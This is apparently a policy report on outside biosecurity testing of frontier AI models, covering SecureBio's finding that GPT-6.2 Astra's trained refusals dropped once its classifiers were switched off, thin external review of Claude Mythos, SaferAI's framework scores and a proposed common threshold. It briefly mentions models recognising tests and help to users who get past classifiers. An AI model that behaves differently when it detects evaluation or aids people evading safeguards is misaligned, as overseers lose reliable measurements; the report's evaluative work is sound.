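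In *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, SecureBio complains that outside testers' access varies by developer, that companies often define the scope of the tests, and that nothing ensures they act on the results. The EU Code only partly addresses these problems. A signatory must give outside testers adequate access, time and information, and must explain whether and how their findings influenced its decision. The signatory doesn't have to follow their advice, but it must not release a model whose risks it judges unacceptable.

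Governments have stronger powers, but they have not systematically tied them to test results. When the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable in 2026, officials raised their concerns through informal talks rather than an established process. The department has kept the right to reimpose its restrictions. SecureBio wants the federal government to require independent biology tests of any model it buys or uses, and to give developers some protection from lawsuits if they submit their models and fix the problems found. This would give large American suppliers a good reason to cooperate, but it would do little about a foreign open-weight model that the government never buys.

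Testers also need money that doesn't come from the companies they test. The EU Code counts an outside evaluator as independent only if it has no financial dependence on the developer. According to Hindustan Times, Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, meant partly to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the lab tests those companies' models, it could be judging developers that provide up to two thirds of its backing.

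### The refusal problem in GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's most important finding about GPT-6.2 Astra concerned its safeguards. To check the refusals trained into the model itself, SecureBio tested an early variant with the separate biology classifiers switched off. The variant refused one class of hazardous request 2.1% of the time, while earlier pre-release models had refused every time.

SecureBio reported this on October 30. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6, and the corrected variant refused every request in the same test. The variants with full production safeguards had refused every request throughout because the classifiers blocked them, so the finding doesn't mean that ordinary users would have received this help. The danger was that one layer of protection had nearly disappeared without affecting the overall result. The model would have refused almost none of these requests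 from someone who got past the classifiers, or from a trusted user for whom OpenAI had turned them off.

A threshold based on scores would have missed the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra was no better than its predecessor at the task in question, but its safeguards failed in a way the predecessor's had not. Any new version needs its safeguards tested again, even if its biology scores have not improved.

The case is good evidence that outside testing can improve a model before release, but weaker evidence that the repair was complete, because the 100% result came from the same test that revealed the fault. A company can train a model to refuse one kind of prompt without making it refuse similar requests in other forms, so new requests would have been a better check. OpenAI also chose to make the repair. If OpenAI had released the early variant behind working classifiers, SecureBio could only have published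 its objection, and its public summary appeared on December 2, 15 days after the launch.

### Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic disclosed no comparable outside check of biological risk for Claude Mythos 5.1. The reviewers who criticised the model's computing budget in September 2026 called this "highly concerning". They could judge Anthropic's conclusion about CB-2 only from the published evidence, much of which was the opinions of a few experts. Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to examine other risks, such as how it behaved when acting autonomously, so it evidently could share a model before release.

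The reviewers asked that, at a minimum, an outside assessor see all the unpublished data, question the company and publish a conclusion. SecureBio had already done something similar for one of Anthropic's Risk Reports. For CB-2, such a review would probably be more useful than another run of the VCT, because an assessor could read the expert teams' plans and decide whether Anthropic had graded them fairly.

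There is no clear public sign that this changed with Mythos 5.2 in November. AISI examined a pre-release version, but the results that drew attention concerned whether the model recognised tests. The main published evidence on CB-2 was again Anthropic's own exercise with expert teams. Outsiders may have examined the biology results privately, but the public cannot tell whether they agreed with the company.

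The contrast with OpenAI is smaller than it first appears. SecureBio's question-and-answer tests are mostly relevant to the lower threshold, and OpenAI itself invited the two scientists it relied on for new ideas about threats. Neither company has let an independent body decide whether its model has crossed the upper biology threshold.

### How SaferAI rates the thresholds

Outsiders can also check the policies themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research group SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, it gives a score, supporting quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement, so companies can see why they lost marks.

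SaferAI looks for a series of linked commitments on thresholds. A company should first state the most risk it will accept, expressed as the likelihood and severity of harm. It should then choose a measurable sign of danger and pair it with a measurable standard for its safeguards. As an invented example, a company might promise that if a model doubles novices' success rate in a laboratory trial, its filters must block 99% of harmful requests in an outside test. The company should also explain why blocking 99% keeps the risk below its limit.

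| SaferAI's result | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest overall (Anthropic) | 34% |
| Median overall | 18% |
| Lowest overall (Cohere) | 8% |
| A company that adopted the best practice found on every criterion | 54% |
| Every company, on defining how much risk it accepts | Below 25% |

The last result is the most relevant to biology. Companies described their limits with words such as "severe" and "acceptable" but gave no measurable conditions for them. SaferAI concluded that the frameworks were more useful for a company's own planning than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

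Some of the low marks reflect the state of the science, because biosecurity has no record comparable to the decades of accidents that aviation regulators can learn from. But missing data can't explain all of the low marks. A company that copied its competitors' best commitments would have scored three times the median.

SaferAI rated companies' written policies, not how well they carried them out, so a cautious company with a vague policy could score below a careless one with a precise policy. After the ratings, in February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed several specific promises, so its 34% score may be out of date.

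### One minimum for every developer

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold that all companies would measure in the same way, though any company could set a stricter one. At present, two companies can release similar models with quite different protections and both claim to have kept their safety commitments. If one chooses a threshold that is weaker or harder to check, its competitors come under pressure to do the same. SaferAI found that several companies already measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company appearing to lower its own.

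The companies partly accept this argument. Anthropic describes safety as a collective action problem, and Google DeepMind says its approach will protect society only if other organisations provide similar protection. In biology, one developer with weak safeguards can undo much of the others' work, because an attacker needs only one model.

Anterola and colleagues themselves raise the objection that the evidence can't yet support a number. Their method produced a possible minimum for automated AI research and rough estimates of harm for cybersecurity, but they found the evidence for biology too thin. A minimum set too low would put filters on harmless models and block legitimate research. If it were too high, companies could treat it as official permission to release anything below it. A single number would also have to account for how a company releases its model, since open weights expose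 the public to more risk than access limited to vetted users.

This is a good reason not to write a VCT score into law, but companies could still use a common method of measurement. They could run the same biology tests with the same budgets, let outsiders repeat them, and publish the results before anyone agrees on the score that should trigger action. The results would show which companies apply weaker safeguards to equally capable models.

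Developers might also be able to agree on a crude minimum before a precise one, such as putting basic biology filters on any model for which they can't rule out meaningful help to novices. OpenAI and Anthropic have done this since 2025, so the rule would mainly affect developers that have not. It would still depend on developers' judgement, and it would do little about open-weight models.

A minimum standard also needs someone to enforce it. On November 18, 2026, California published recommendations for safety standards and continuing oversight of AI developers, but they are not yet law (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Until a legislature or regulator adopts a common standard, a developer can lawfully reject the minimum and keep its own standard.
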